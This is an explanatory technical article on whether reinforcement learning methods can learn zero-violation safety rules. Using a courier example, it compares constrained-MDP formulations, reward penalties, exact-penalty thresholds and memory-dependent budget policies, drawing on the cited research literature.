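# Can zero-tolerance safety requirements be learned by standard optimization methods?

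## What a rule of zero violations asks of a learning system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to choose actions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards behavior that scores well. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. Most reinforcement learning methods are designed to achieve a high average score.

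A zero-tolerance requirement means that a specified event, called a violation, must never occur, however rare it would be or whatever benefit would come with it. For example, a delivery robot must not hit a pedestrian, no matter how many deliveries it makes on time. Standard optimization methods are built to raise an average. Whether they can produce an agent that obeys such a rule is partly a mathematical question and partly an engineering one, and the answer depends a good deal on what "never" is taken to mean.

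### States, rewards and policies

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the future depends only on the present state, not on how the agent got there. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as the process having no memory.

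A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy also uses the past. Either kind can be randomized, so that, for instance, the agent turns left with probability 0.3 whenever it reaches a certain corner.

The agent's total score for a run, its return, is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy assigns γ two roles. It keeps the sum finite when the run has no end, and it puts more weight on early rewards: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The objective, J(π), is the expected return of policy π, that is, the average over all the runs the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability.

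Two families of methods search for a policy with a high J(π). Value-based methods estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The Bellman equation ties these numbers together:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The equation reduces a problem about whole futures to a problem about one step. Q-learning, the best-known method of the family, keeps a table of estimates and after every move shifts one entry towards the right-hand side of the equation. *A review on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (2019) explains that once the table satisfies the equation, the optimal policy is to take the action with the highest entry in each state. In a finite MDP with one reward signal, that policy can be stationary and deterministic, and it is optimal from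 every starting state.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust a policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected score. To find that direction, they run the policy many times and compare each run's score with a baseline. They then make the actions from runs that scored above the baseline more likely and those from runs below it less likely. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) points out that the same method works for any bounded function of a run, so it can estimate the gradient of a safety measure as well as that of a reward.

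Both families of methods use expectations. Value-based methods average over possible next states, and gradient methods average over sampled runs, so both weight a rare event by its probability.

Researchers usually express safety rules with a constrained MDP, a framework Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph. It adds a second signal, the cost, separate from the reward. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d. For a zero-tolerance requirement, the natural cost is a positive number, most simply 1, when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise.

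### A courier with two routes

Suppose a courier agent picks one of two routes for each trip. The fast route crosses a yard where people walk, so it carries a probability p of a violation. It earns a reward of 10 whether or not a violation happens. The safe route earns 8 and carries no risk. Each violation has a cost of 1. An agent that maximizes reward alone takes the fast route at every value of p, including p = 1.

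There are four common ways to turn "never violate" into a condition on the courier's policy. For an episode of a single trip they come to this:

| Reading | Condition | When the courier may take the fast route |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | Always if p ≤ d, otherwise with probability d/p |
| Chance constraint | P(cₜ > 0 at some step t) ≤ δ | Always if p ≤ δ, otherwise with probability δ/p |
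| Almost-sure constraint | P(cₜ > 0 at some step t) = 0 | Only if p = 0 |
| Strict priority | Highest P(no violation) first, then highest expected reward | Only if p = 0 |

The expected-cost interpretation allows violations up to a limit. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the best permitted policy takes the fast route on one trip in ten, for an average reward of 8.2. The optimizer uses the whole allowance because taking the fast route more often increases the average reward.

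A chance constraint limits how many runs contain a violation, however many each contains. Over a single trip this is the same as limiting expected cost, but over longer runs the two come apart. Take two policies that each average 0.05 violations per run. One of them commits a single violation in 5% of its runs, and the other commits five violations in 1% of its runs. An expected-cost limit treats them alike, whereas a chance constraint with δ = 0.02 rejects the former and admits the latter. There is a one-way relation between the two readings, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive from the rule that the probability of a union is at most the sum of the probabilities:

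P(at least one unsafe state) ≤ E[number of unsafe states visited]

So a low enough limit on the expected count also enforces the chance constraint, though the policy usually earns less reward than the chance constraint would allow. The inequality applies to an undiscounted count. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 adds 0.37 to the discounted cost, so a discounted limit restricts late violations less than early ones.

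The almost-sure constraint applies to individual runs instead of an average over them. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) sets a damage budget Δ and requires the total damage in a run to be at most Δ with probability one. Zero tolerance is the strictest case, Δ = 0. Other formulations in the survey by Wachi and coauthors limit the damage at each step instead of the total. When the limit is zero, the two requirements are equivalent, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is.

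Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering after the way a dictionary sorts words, ranks policies without setting any limit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds it from an axiom it names Safety First. Under this axiom, mixing any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, into a safe prospect makes it rank below every wholly safe prospect. Together with the usual axioms of rational choice (one of them, continuity, now restricted to safe outcomes), this implies that the agent compares probabilities of safety first and considers reward only when those are exactly equal. For the courier, the safe route wins at p = 0.1 and even at p = 0.000000001, but the fast route wins at p = 0. Expected utility with a single number per outcome cannot reproduce that jump, because it varies smoothly as the probabilities change.

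The almost-sure constraint and strict priority give the same answer on the courier's problem. In a path-planning example from Shakerinava and coauthors, a hard limit of zero and strict priority also lead to the same path around a danger zone, while an agent given a positive limit or a penalty goes through the zone to save time. The two strict readings differ when every route carries some risk. If roadworks put a risk of 0.001 on the courier's safe route and the fast route has a risk of 0.01, no policy satisfies the almost-sure constraint. Under strict priority, the agent takes the route with the 0.001 risk, so it can follow the rule perfectly and still commit violations.

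### Why a limit of zero is unlike any other limit

At d = 0, the expected-cost constraint is as strict as the almost-sure constraint, although it seems the loosest of the readings. Because costs are non-negative and γ is positive, a run's total discounted cost, X, is zero if the run contains no violation and positive if it contains one.

- If violations have probability zero, X is zero with probability one, and so its expectation is zero.
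- If violations have positive probability, there is some amount ε > 0 that X reaches with positive probability. The expectation of X is then at least ε · P(X ≥ ε), which is more than zero.

An expected cost of zero is thus equivalent to no violation with probability one. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this equivalence to replace the almost-sure safety constraint with an expected cost of zero, which standard constrained methods can at least accept as input. Castellano and coauthors do the same for a 0/1 damage signal.

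An expected cost of zero rules out violations only if costs can't be negative. The general definition in *Constrained Policy Optimization* lets a cost be any real number. If a careful maneuver had a negative cost, it could cancel out a violation, and the expected cost could be zero even though people got hurt. Discounting doesn't cause this problem when the limit is zero, because it shrinks the contribution of a late violation but never removes it.

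The equivalence fails as soon as d is positive, and it fails badly. Castellano and coauthors show this with about the smallest example possible. An agent in a single state can go left, which earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves it where it was, or go right, which ends the episode. Under the constraint that expected damage be at most c, the optimal stationary policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. For c = 5 that is 5/6. The average damage is then exactly 5, as required, but about a third of episodes exceed 5, since the chance of six left moves in a row is (5/6)⁶, or 0.33. The optimal policy under an almost-sure budget of 5 does 5 units of damage every time. (It has to count its moves to do so, which a stationary policy cannot.)

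Positive limits are nevertheless the norm. Wagner and coauthors note that researchers using Safety Gymnasium, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, commonly set the cost limit at 25. They object that such a number confuses the statement of the problem with a setting tuned to make training go smoothly. When they raised the limit from 0 to 15, existing algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks, with no substantial gain in reward. Their objection seems fair where the cost represents collisions, but weaker where it represents battery use or wear, and they accept positive limits in those cases.

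The field's use of "zero constraint violation" obscures the difference between limiting average harm and ruling out every harmful event. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves "zero constraint violation" for every policy its algorithm executes. The constraint keeps expected cost within a threshold d, which the paper's assumptions make strictly positive. If d = 0.001, a courier that injures somebody once in a thousand trips satisfies the constraint. The theorem is strong because it covers the whole of learning, but it limits only the average cost.

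### Three demands that pass under one name

Even when "never" is read as "almost surely", "the agent must never do this" can mean three different requirements for the agent's builders. They may have to ensure that the finished policy commits no violations, ensure that the agent commits none while it learns, or know in advance that there will be none.

Much of the literature addresses only the safety of the finished policy. Wagner and coauthors, for example, explicitly assume that training takes place in simulation or another setting that contains the damage. That assumption does not hold for a robot that learns among people or a system that learns on patients. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses that case by requiring the constraint to hold almost surely during training too. The survey of constraint formulations marks whether each algorithm it lists has a theoretical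 guarantee for training, for the policy after convergence, or for both. Several of the most widely used methods are marked for neither, including Constrained Policy Optimization, although Achiam and coauthors prove a bound for each of its updates. That bound allows expected cost to exceed d by an amount that grows with the size of the permitted step, so some violation remains possible even at d = 0.

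A policy can be free of violations without anyone knowing that it is. Expected cost is an average over infinitely many runs, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and experimenters can only estimate it from finitely many. If the courier's fast route has p = 0.001, a test of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of showing no violations. Theorems in this area often add a confidence level. The one in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of the learning process. This δ measures the risk that the guarantee itself fails, whereas the δ in a chance constraint measures how often a policy that meets the guarantee may still violate. A reader who sees only the symbol can easily confuse "we are 99% confident that there will be no violations" with "there will be violations in at most 1% of runs".

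The demands also conflict. If the courier does not know p, it can find out by trial only by taking the fast route, and if p is positive, every trial risks the event that the rule forbids. Learning safely from the first step therefore requires prior knowledge. Li and coauthors assume that the learner starts with a policy it already knows to be safe with a margin, such as a cautious hand-written controller for driving. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data avoids new violations during training, but careful operators produce records that contain no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this situation, with a cost of 0 or 1 whose total must stay at zero and data that contain no unsafe examples. To compensate, the learner also receives a description of the constraint in ordinary language.

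### Where the difficulties lie

Training the courier under a rule of zero violations meets three obstacles, in roughly this order. The obvious first step is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but the penalty has to grow as p shrinks, and the designer doesn't know p. Next, some rules make the right action depend on what has already happened, which a stationary policy ignores. Finally, a value-based method that puts safety strictly first must detect exact ties between values, but its estimates of those values are never exact.

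Many gradient methods learn a multiplier, an adjustable weight on violations, and much of the theory behind them assumes that some policy keeps expected violations strictly below the limit. No policy can do this when the limit is zero. In some situations every available action risks a violation, so a rule requiring safety with probability one permits none of them. Once violations stop, the agent no longer receives the signal that taught it to avoid them. A finite number of trials without violations cannot distinguish a violation probability of zero from a very small one.

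A designer can avoid several of these obstacles by blocking forbidden actions outside the learned policy, if there is a reliable test for which actions to block. Such a test is plausible for a courier in a mapped yard, but for a language-model agent that writes code and sends messages, it may be hard even to define the violation precisely enough for a machine to check.

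## Writing the prohibition as a penalty in the reward

The simplest way to train an agent not to do something is to subtract a penalty M from its reward each time it does it. The designer chooses M and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the modified reward, without defining a separate cost signal or setting a limit.

For the courier, the fast route now has an expected reward of 10 − pM, while the safe route still earns 8. The agent therefore takes the fast route whenever

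M < 2/p

With p = 0.001 the penalty has to exceed 2,000 before the courier stays out of the yard, and with p = 0.000001 it has to exceed 2 million. No finite penalty M works for every p, because taking the shortcut for the extra 2 points increases the expected reward whenever the risk is below 2/M. The required penalty also grows with the reward for the shortcut. A penalty of 3,000 deters the courier from a risk of 0.001 when the shortcut adds 2 points, but not when it adds 20.

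A single reward can thus penalize violations. Whether it can also prohibit them entirely depends on what the designer knows about the environment when choosing M, so there are correct proofs both that it can and that it can't.

### Why one number per outcome cannot express "never" in general

The negative result comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. They proved that if someone's preferences satisfy four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Three of the axioms are completeness, transitivity and independence. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles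 of preference. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Only the fourth axiom, continuity, conflicts with a prohibition. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that some mixture of A and C be exactly as good as B. For the courier, let A be a fast trip without a violation, B a safe trip and C a violation. With M = 2,000, these are worth 10, 8 and −1,990, so a 99.9% chance of A with a 0.1% chance of C is worth exactly 8, the same as B. Raising M moves the chance of A needed to match B closer to 100%, but it never reaches 100%.

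Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the Safety First axiom removes that point. Suppose A and B are safe prospects, A is better than B, and C is the unsafe outcome. By the axiom, any mixture of A and C ranks below B if C has a nonzero probability. If the probability of C is zero, the mixture is just A, which ranks above B. No mixture is therefore tied with B, which violates continuity.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if one drops continuity and keeps the other three axioms, preferences still follow expected utility, but each outcome needs a list of numbers instead of one. The agent compares these lists lexicographically. Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the list, but two numbers are enough under Safety First, where continuity still holds among safe outcomes.

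Comparing a route with a risk of 0.01 to one with a risk of 0.001 shows why. Both contain a 0.001 chance of a violation, and independence lets us cancel that common part. This leaves a choice between a wholly safe prospect and one with roughly a 0.009 chance of a violation, so Safety First favors the safe one whatever the rewards. If the two risks are equal, the unsafe parts cancel completely and only the rewards are left to compare. Shakerinava and coauthors therefore give each safe outcome the pair (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome the pair (−1, 0). Averaging over the possible outcomes gives (−p, 10(1 − p)) for the courier's fast route and (0, 8) for the safe route. At p = 0.001, the safe route is preferred because its first number is higher. At p = 0, the first numbers are equal, so the fast route is preferred for its higher second number.

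No formula can assign each such pair a real number while preserving their order. Each level of risk would need its own interval on the number line, from the number assigned to the worst reward at that risk to the number assigned to the best, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of risk but only countably many rational numbers.

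### The best policy and the ranking of all policies

These axioms cover every conceivable lottery, which may be more than a designer with one environment in mind needs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, fix the environment and still reach a negative result. They prove that a scalar Markov reward (one number per step, depending only on the current state and action) can reproduce a ranking of policies defined by several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Strict priority and maximizing one reward subject to a minimum on another both fail this condition, except in degenerate cases.

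The courier with two routes happens to be a degenerate case. The more often it takes the fast route, the more it earns and the less safe it is, so the two signals rank all its policies in opposite orders. Any penalty above 2/p then reproduces strict priority exactly. Adding a third route changes this. Let the new route be slow, free of risk and worth 5 points, and keep p = 0.001. Consider two policies:

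- Policy A always takes the slow route.
- Policy B takes the safe route but switches to the fast one with a small probability x.

Strict priority ranks A above B for every x > 0. With a penalty, A scores 5 and B scores 8 + x(2 − 0.001M), so for any finite M, a small enough x puts B above A. For example, with M = 10,000 and x = 1/10,000, B scores 7.9992. The best policy under that penalty is still to always take the safe route, which is correct, so only the ranking of the other policies is wrong.

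Skalse and Abate think the whole ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so a reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does produce. They accept that some scalar reward can always make a particular stationary deterministic policy come out best. Their point about imperfect policies seems right especially for zero-tolerance rules, because a learner that stops slightly short of the optimum may well stop at something like policy B.

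### Why a large enough penalty works in a known environment

The positive result concerns only the best policy. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and one of them is optimal for any single reward signal. Some of these policies never violate, and each of the others has a positive expected number of (discounted) violations. Call the smallest of those positive numbers ρ, and let G be the most that any violating policy can earn beyond the best violation-free one. If

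M > G/ρ

then every violating policy scores below the best violation-free policy. For the courier, G = 2 and ρ = p, which gives the threshold of 2/p again.

This is compatible with the impossibility proof, because Safety First covers every probability above zero, however small, whereas a given finite environment has a smallest positive risk. Shakerinava and coauthors want a statement of preferences that holds in any environment, and they add that simpler scalar rewards may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. The practical difficulty is that to know ρ, a designer would already have to know nearly everything about how violations happen.

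Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result for deterministic systems, including some with continuous states. If failure always occurs within a bounded time after it becomes unavoidable, some finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe, and so does any larger penalty. They also find that penalties work better for a limit of zero than for a positive limit. The courier that should take the fast route on one trip in ten (p = 0.01, with a limit of 0.001) shows why. With a penalty below 200, the agent always takes the fast route, and with a penalty above 200 it never does. At exactly 200, all mixtures score the same, so the reward does not favor one in ten. With a limit of zero, the designer only has to make the penalty large enough.

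### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, replace the unknown ρ with a number of steps, H, that an engineer might estimate. In their example, a car is approaching a pedestrian and is so close and moving so fast that it will hit them even if it brakes at once. They call such a state irrecoverable, and assume that a violation then follows within H steps whatever the agent does. For the car, H is at most the time it takes to stop.

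In their setup, the environment is deterministic, ordinary rewards lie between r and R, and an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every later step. To find how large C must be for every safe action to have a higher value than every unsafe one, they compare the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one.

1. An unsafe action can earn at most R for H steps, followed by −C forever. Its discounted total is at most [R(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).
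2. A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever, so it is worth at least r / (1 − γ).
3. Requiring the first amount to be smaller than the second, and solving for C, gives

C > (R − r)/γᴴ − R

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C only has to exceed 0.106. This is small because the penalty applies at every step after the violation; the equivalent one-time penalty would be 10.6. To use the bound, the designer has to specify which states count as violations, but not which ones are irrecoverable.

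This result depends heavily on determinism. If an unsafe action instead leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, and a risk-free alternative exists, the same comparison gives C > (R − r)/(qγᴴ) − R. At q = 0.001 the required penalty rises from 0.106 to about 1,105, so small probabilities cause the same problem as in the courier example. Thomas and coauthors sketch an extension in which the better action may also carry risk, up to a level p. Their condition has qγᴴ − p in a denominator, so the required penalty grows without limit as qγᴴ falls towards p.

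They built an algorithm on the deterministic bound and tested it on four simulated robots, whose violations were falling over or, for a running "cheetah", touching the ground with its head. The algorithm learns a model of the robot's motion, simulates ten steps ahead, and sets C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. It matched or exceeded the returns of four existing safe-learning methods that work without such a model, and it committed far fewer violations during training, though not zero. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower learning. The theory requires taking the worst case over all motions possible under the model, but they averaged over these motions instead because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

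### Learning the penalty from experience

In *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023), the agent estimates the penalty itself. The tasks are undiscounted, and every episode ends in either an acceptable state or an unsafe one. *ROSARL* defines a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, even if that minimum is above zero.

Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and policies. The controllability K measures how much the choice of policy affects safety: for each pair of policies one finds the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. If the lowest and highest ordinary rewards are r and R, and the reward for an unsafe ending is below both r and

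(r − R) · D/K

then every optimal policy is safe in the sense defined. For the courier D = 1, K = p, r = 8 and R = 10, so the formula gives −2/p, or −2,000 at p = 0.001.

The theorem's further claim, that any milder penalty produces an unsafe policy, is too strong. In this scheme the penalty replaces the reward of 10 instead of being subtracted from it, so the courier already prefers the safe route at any value below −1,990. The formula is best read as giving a sufficient penalty.

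Computing D and K exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves. The algorithm instead tracks the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state and uses their difference as the penalty. This drops the factor 1/K, which makes no difference in a deterministic environment, where K is 1. In a random environment, the paper relies on violations to lower the value estimates and so increase the penalty. That could easily fail for the courier. Its estimates start at 0 and rise to about 10, so the penalty is about 10, and one violation in a thousand trips would barely lower the estimates.

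The experiments involve much more frequent accidents. In a small grid world with a lava square, where a random move replaced the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones to slow learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the experimenters made the moves more random. In a harder simulated task, a robot had to reach goals without touching any hazard, and a collision ended the episode. Constrained Policy Optimization and a method with a learned multiplier both still failed often, even with their cost limits set to zero. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but lost some reward. This is good evidence that a well-chosen penalty can outperform dedicated constrained methods, though the failure rate was still above zero.

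### Continuous choices

Optimization theory has an older result of the same kind, called exact penalties. An appendix to *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) states it for maximizing a concave function f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b, where g is convex. If κ exceeds a finite threshold, the maximizers of f(x) − κ · max(0, g(x) − b) are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. The threshold is the constraint's optimal Lagrange multiplier, the value that a learned multiplier is supposed to find. The kink in the penalty at g(x) = b matters because smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically become exact only as their weight goes to infinity, as *CSPO* (2026) notes.

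The theorem also assumes strict feasibility, meaning g(x) < b for some x, which a limit of zero rules out. Without conditions of this type, the required weight may diverge to infinity, according to *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026).

A variant of the courier example shows this. Suppose the courier chooses a speed v between 0 and 1 in the yard, earns 2v extra points for it, and causes a violation with probability v². The only speed that satisfies the rule is 0. With a penalty M of at least 1, the agent maximizes 2v − Mv², and the best speed is v = 1/M. At M = 1,000 the courier still moves at a speed of 0.001, with a violation probability of one in a million. Even though the designer knows the environment perfectly, no finite penalty makes the courier stop completely, because near zero the risk shrinks faster than the gain. The finite argument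 fails here because there is no smallest positive risk.

### What goes wrong in training

Even where a sufficient penalty exists, it can be impractically large, partly because of discounting. At γ = 0.99, an event 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. If the courier leaves a gate open and someone gets hurt 500 steps later, a penalty of 2,000 counts as only 13 when the courier decides whether to close the gate. In the bound of Thomas and coauthors, raising H from 10 to 500 raises C from 0.106 to about 151. Massiani and colleagues also find that the required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the agent's planning horizon.

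A discount factor closer to 1 helps because delayed penalties keep more of their weight. At 0.999, a penalty 500 steps away still counts for about 61% of its value. But a higher discount factor can also backfire. If ordinary safe steps carry a negative reward, it gives more weight to future losses, so failing early to end the episode may yield a higher return. Massiani and coauthors suggest applying the penalty at the first state from which failure is inevitable, where the designer can identify that state. The penalty needed also depends on the ordinary reward. In their model of a satellite, a reward of 1 for being near the target altitude at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect the reward while already doomed to crash or drift away. When they rewarded only a stable position at the target, any penalty above zero was enough.

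Large penalties also dominate the training signal. With p = 0.001 and M = 10,000, well above the threshold, about 90% of batches of 100 fast trips contain no violation, and in those batches the fast route looks 2 points better than the safe one. In a batch with one violation, it looks 98 points worse. The average over many batches is correct, but a gradient method updates on each batch separately, so it drifts towards the yard most of the time and occasionally gets a large push away. *CSPO* describes this amplified variance and overly conservative behavior as the usual drawbacks of a large penalty in deep reinforcement learning.

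By design, some widely used algorithms never reduce the probability of a forbidden action to exactly zero. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward to encourage exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting optimal policy gives every action a positive probability, so no finite penalty eliminates the forbidden ones. For the courier with p = 0.001, M = 10,000 and a bonus weight of 1, the fast route has a value of 0 and the safe one a value of 8, and the agent takes the fast route about once in 3,000 trips. The paper proves that a large enough penalty makes the probability of each forbidden action arbitrarily small. Above a finite threshold, the most probable action in every state is safe, so an operator can remove the remaining risk by switching off the randomness after training. The proof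 covers optimal policies in finite, deterministic environments.

In experiments, the right penalty varies a good deal between tasks. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test with soft actor-critic in which one penalty weight was multiplied by 0.1 and by 10. With the smaller weight, simulated drones and walking robots stayed safe, but two versions of a pole-balancing task had violations in 26% and 56% of episodes. With the larger weight, pole-balancing became safe with no loss of reward, but returns on the drone tasks fell by 44% to 61%.

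The thresholds in this section also assume that the learner finds an optimal policy for the penalized reward. Massiani and coauthors (2021) left open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network only approximates the values. In their review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write that reward design can encourage safe behavior but that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently guarantee it.

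One might try to avoid choosing M by making it infinite. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which concerns training language models to reason within a worst-case cost limit, proves that if the best policy's value stays finite as the penalty grows without bound, that policy has zero probability of a violation. The value stays finite whenever at least one policy with a finite expected reward satisfies the constraint. If no such policy exists, every policy has a value of minus infinity, so the reward can't be used to rank them.

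This happens to the courier when roadworks leave it only two routes, with risks of 0.001 and 0.01. Both routes are then worth minus infinity, so the courier has no reason to prefer the safer one. Any finite penalty above 222 would make it choose the safer route, as strict priority does.

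## When the best permitted policy needs memory

An ordinary finite MDP with discounted rewards always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. With a constraint, the best permitted policy may have to choose different actions in the same state, depending on what has already happened. Standard algorithms usually learn stationary policies, which cannot take that history into account. For a prohibition, the need for memory depends on whether the limit is exactly zero and whether the rule refers to past events.

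### Counting down a damage budget

Castellano and colleagues show the problem with the one-state example from the first section, where each left move earns one unit of reward and does one of damage, and going right ends the episode. Suppose the agent may do at most 3 units of damage, with probability one. The best policy goes left three times and then right, for a reward of 3. No stationary policy can do this, because the agent is always in the same state and so goes left with the same probability q each time. If q is above zero, the agent goes left four times in a row with probability q⁴, which is also above zero. Even with q = 0.1, it breaks the constraint in one run out of 10,000. The only permitted stationary policy always goes right and earns nothing.

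The best permitted policy doesn't need memory when the safety requirement is a limit on expected damage. Expected reward and expected damage are sums over steps, so they depend only on how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. A stationary randomized policy can match the averages of any policy, including one with memory.

In the one-state example, a clock is enough memory, since three left moves always do 3 units of damage. A clock is not enough in a variant from the same paper, where each left move does 1 unit of damage with probability 0.6. An agent that knows only the time can still go left at most three times, because four left moves might all do damage. An agent that tracks the damage can keep going left until it has done 3 units, which takes five moves on average. McMahan and Zhu prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that policies with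 no record of past damage can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

Castellano and coauthors solve this by adding the remaining budget, K, to the state. K starts at 3 and falls by one with each unit of damage. In the enlarged MDP, a violation means doing damage when K is already 0. The budget of 3 thus becomes a rule of zero violations, and a stationary policy is again enough.

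### The smallest sufficient budget

The agent also needs to know which actions it can afford. Let k(s, a) be the smallest remaining budget with which it can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within the budget, provided that it acts well afterwards. Castellano and coauthors prove that this number satisfies a recursion similar to the Bellman equation:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

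D is 1 if the move from s to s′ can do damage, and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers everything that could happen, because the guarantee must hold with probability one. The minimum is there because the agent can choose its next action.

Suppose that damage, for the courier, means scraping its vehicle. It can leave the depot in three ways:

- The footpath leads to the customer without any risk of a scrape.
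- The road usually leads straight to the customer, but 5% of the time the courier ends up at roadworks, where it may scrape the vehicle as it squeezes past.
- The way into the yard is tight, so the courier may scrape the vehicle there. It can then leave by a narrow gate, with the risk of another scrape, or by a wide gate, with none.

To find k, one sets every entry to 0 and applies the recursion until nothing changes:

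| State | Action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Footpath | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot | Road | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Depot | Yard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Roadworks | Squeeze past | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yard | Narrow gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yard | Wide gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A third round changes nothing. The road needs two rounds because its possible scrape is two steps away. Starting from 0 matters because adding the same constant to every entry gives another solution. With a budget of 0, the courier must take the footpath. With a budget of 1, all three ways are open, but the courier's choice in the yard depends on whether it scraped the vehicle on the way in. If it did, it must use the wide gate. Otherwise, it may use either gate.

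The 5% chance of meeting roadworks never enters the calculation. The result would be the same at one in a million, because the recursion depends only on which transitions are possible. To learn k, the agent therefore has to see each possible transition once, without estimating how likely it is. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, Castellano and coauthors show that

(1/μ) · log(2|S|²|A|/δ)

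trials of each action in each state are enough, with confidence 1 − δ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With four states, three actions, μ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 184 trials. The designer has to know μ, however, and some of the trials will do damage.

McMahan and Zhu extend the approach to costs of any size. The agent still needs to remember only the running total, but finding the best policy becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. An agent with a single state faces the same problem if it chooses at each step whether to take an item, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. A slight change in the budget can also make the best achievable reward jump. For example, lowering the budget from 1 to 0.999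 excludes an item that weighs 1. If the budget is zero and costs can't be negative, the running total of a permitted run is always 0, so the enlarged MDP is no bigger than the original.

### Training a neural network with the budget as an input

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the same idea to neural networks and continuous costs ("Sauté" stands for "safety augmented"). The policy receives the remaining budget z as an extra input, which starts at the limit d and changes at every step:

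zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor for costs. Dividing by γ rescales the budget so that the same update works at every step. While z is at least 0, the agent receives its normal score. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed loss n at each step instead. Ideally n would be infinite, like the penalty in the previous section. Sootla and coauthors prove that as n grows, the optimal values converge to those for infinite n.

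The method changes only the environment, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. In a pendulum swing-up task with a cost budget of 30, three standard algorithms used with it stayed within the budget in the test runs, while Constrained Policy Optimization and methods with a learned multiplier sometimes exceeded it. With 100 test runs for each of five training seeds, this is good evidence that the violation rate is low, but it can't prove that the rate is zero. In a harder navigation task, a few runs of the new method also exceeded the budget.

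The experimenters also removed the budget from the policy's input. On a double pendulum, the agent became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and performed the task worse, as one would expect of a policy that can't adjust to how much is left. The change made little difference on the single pendulum, because all runs started from nearly the same position and the state therefore already indicated roughly how much budget the agent had used.

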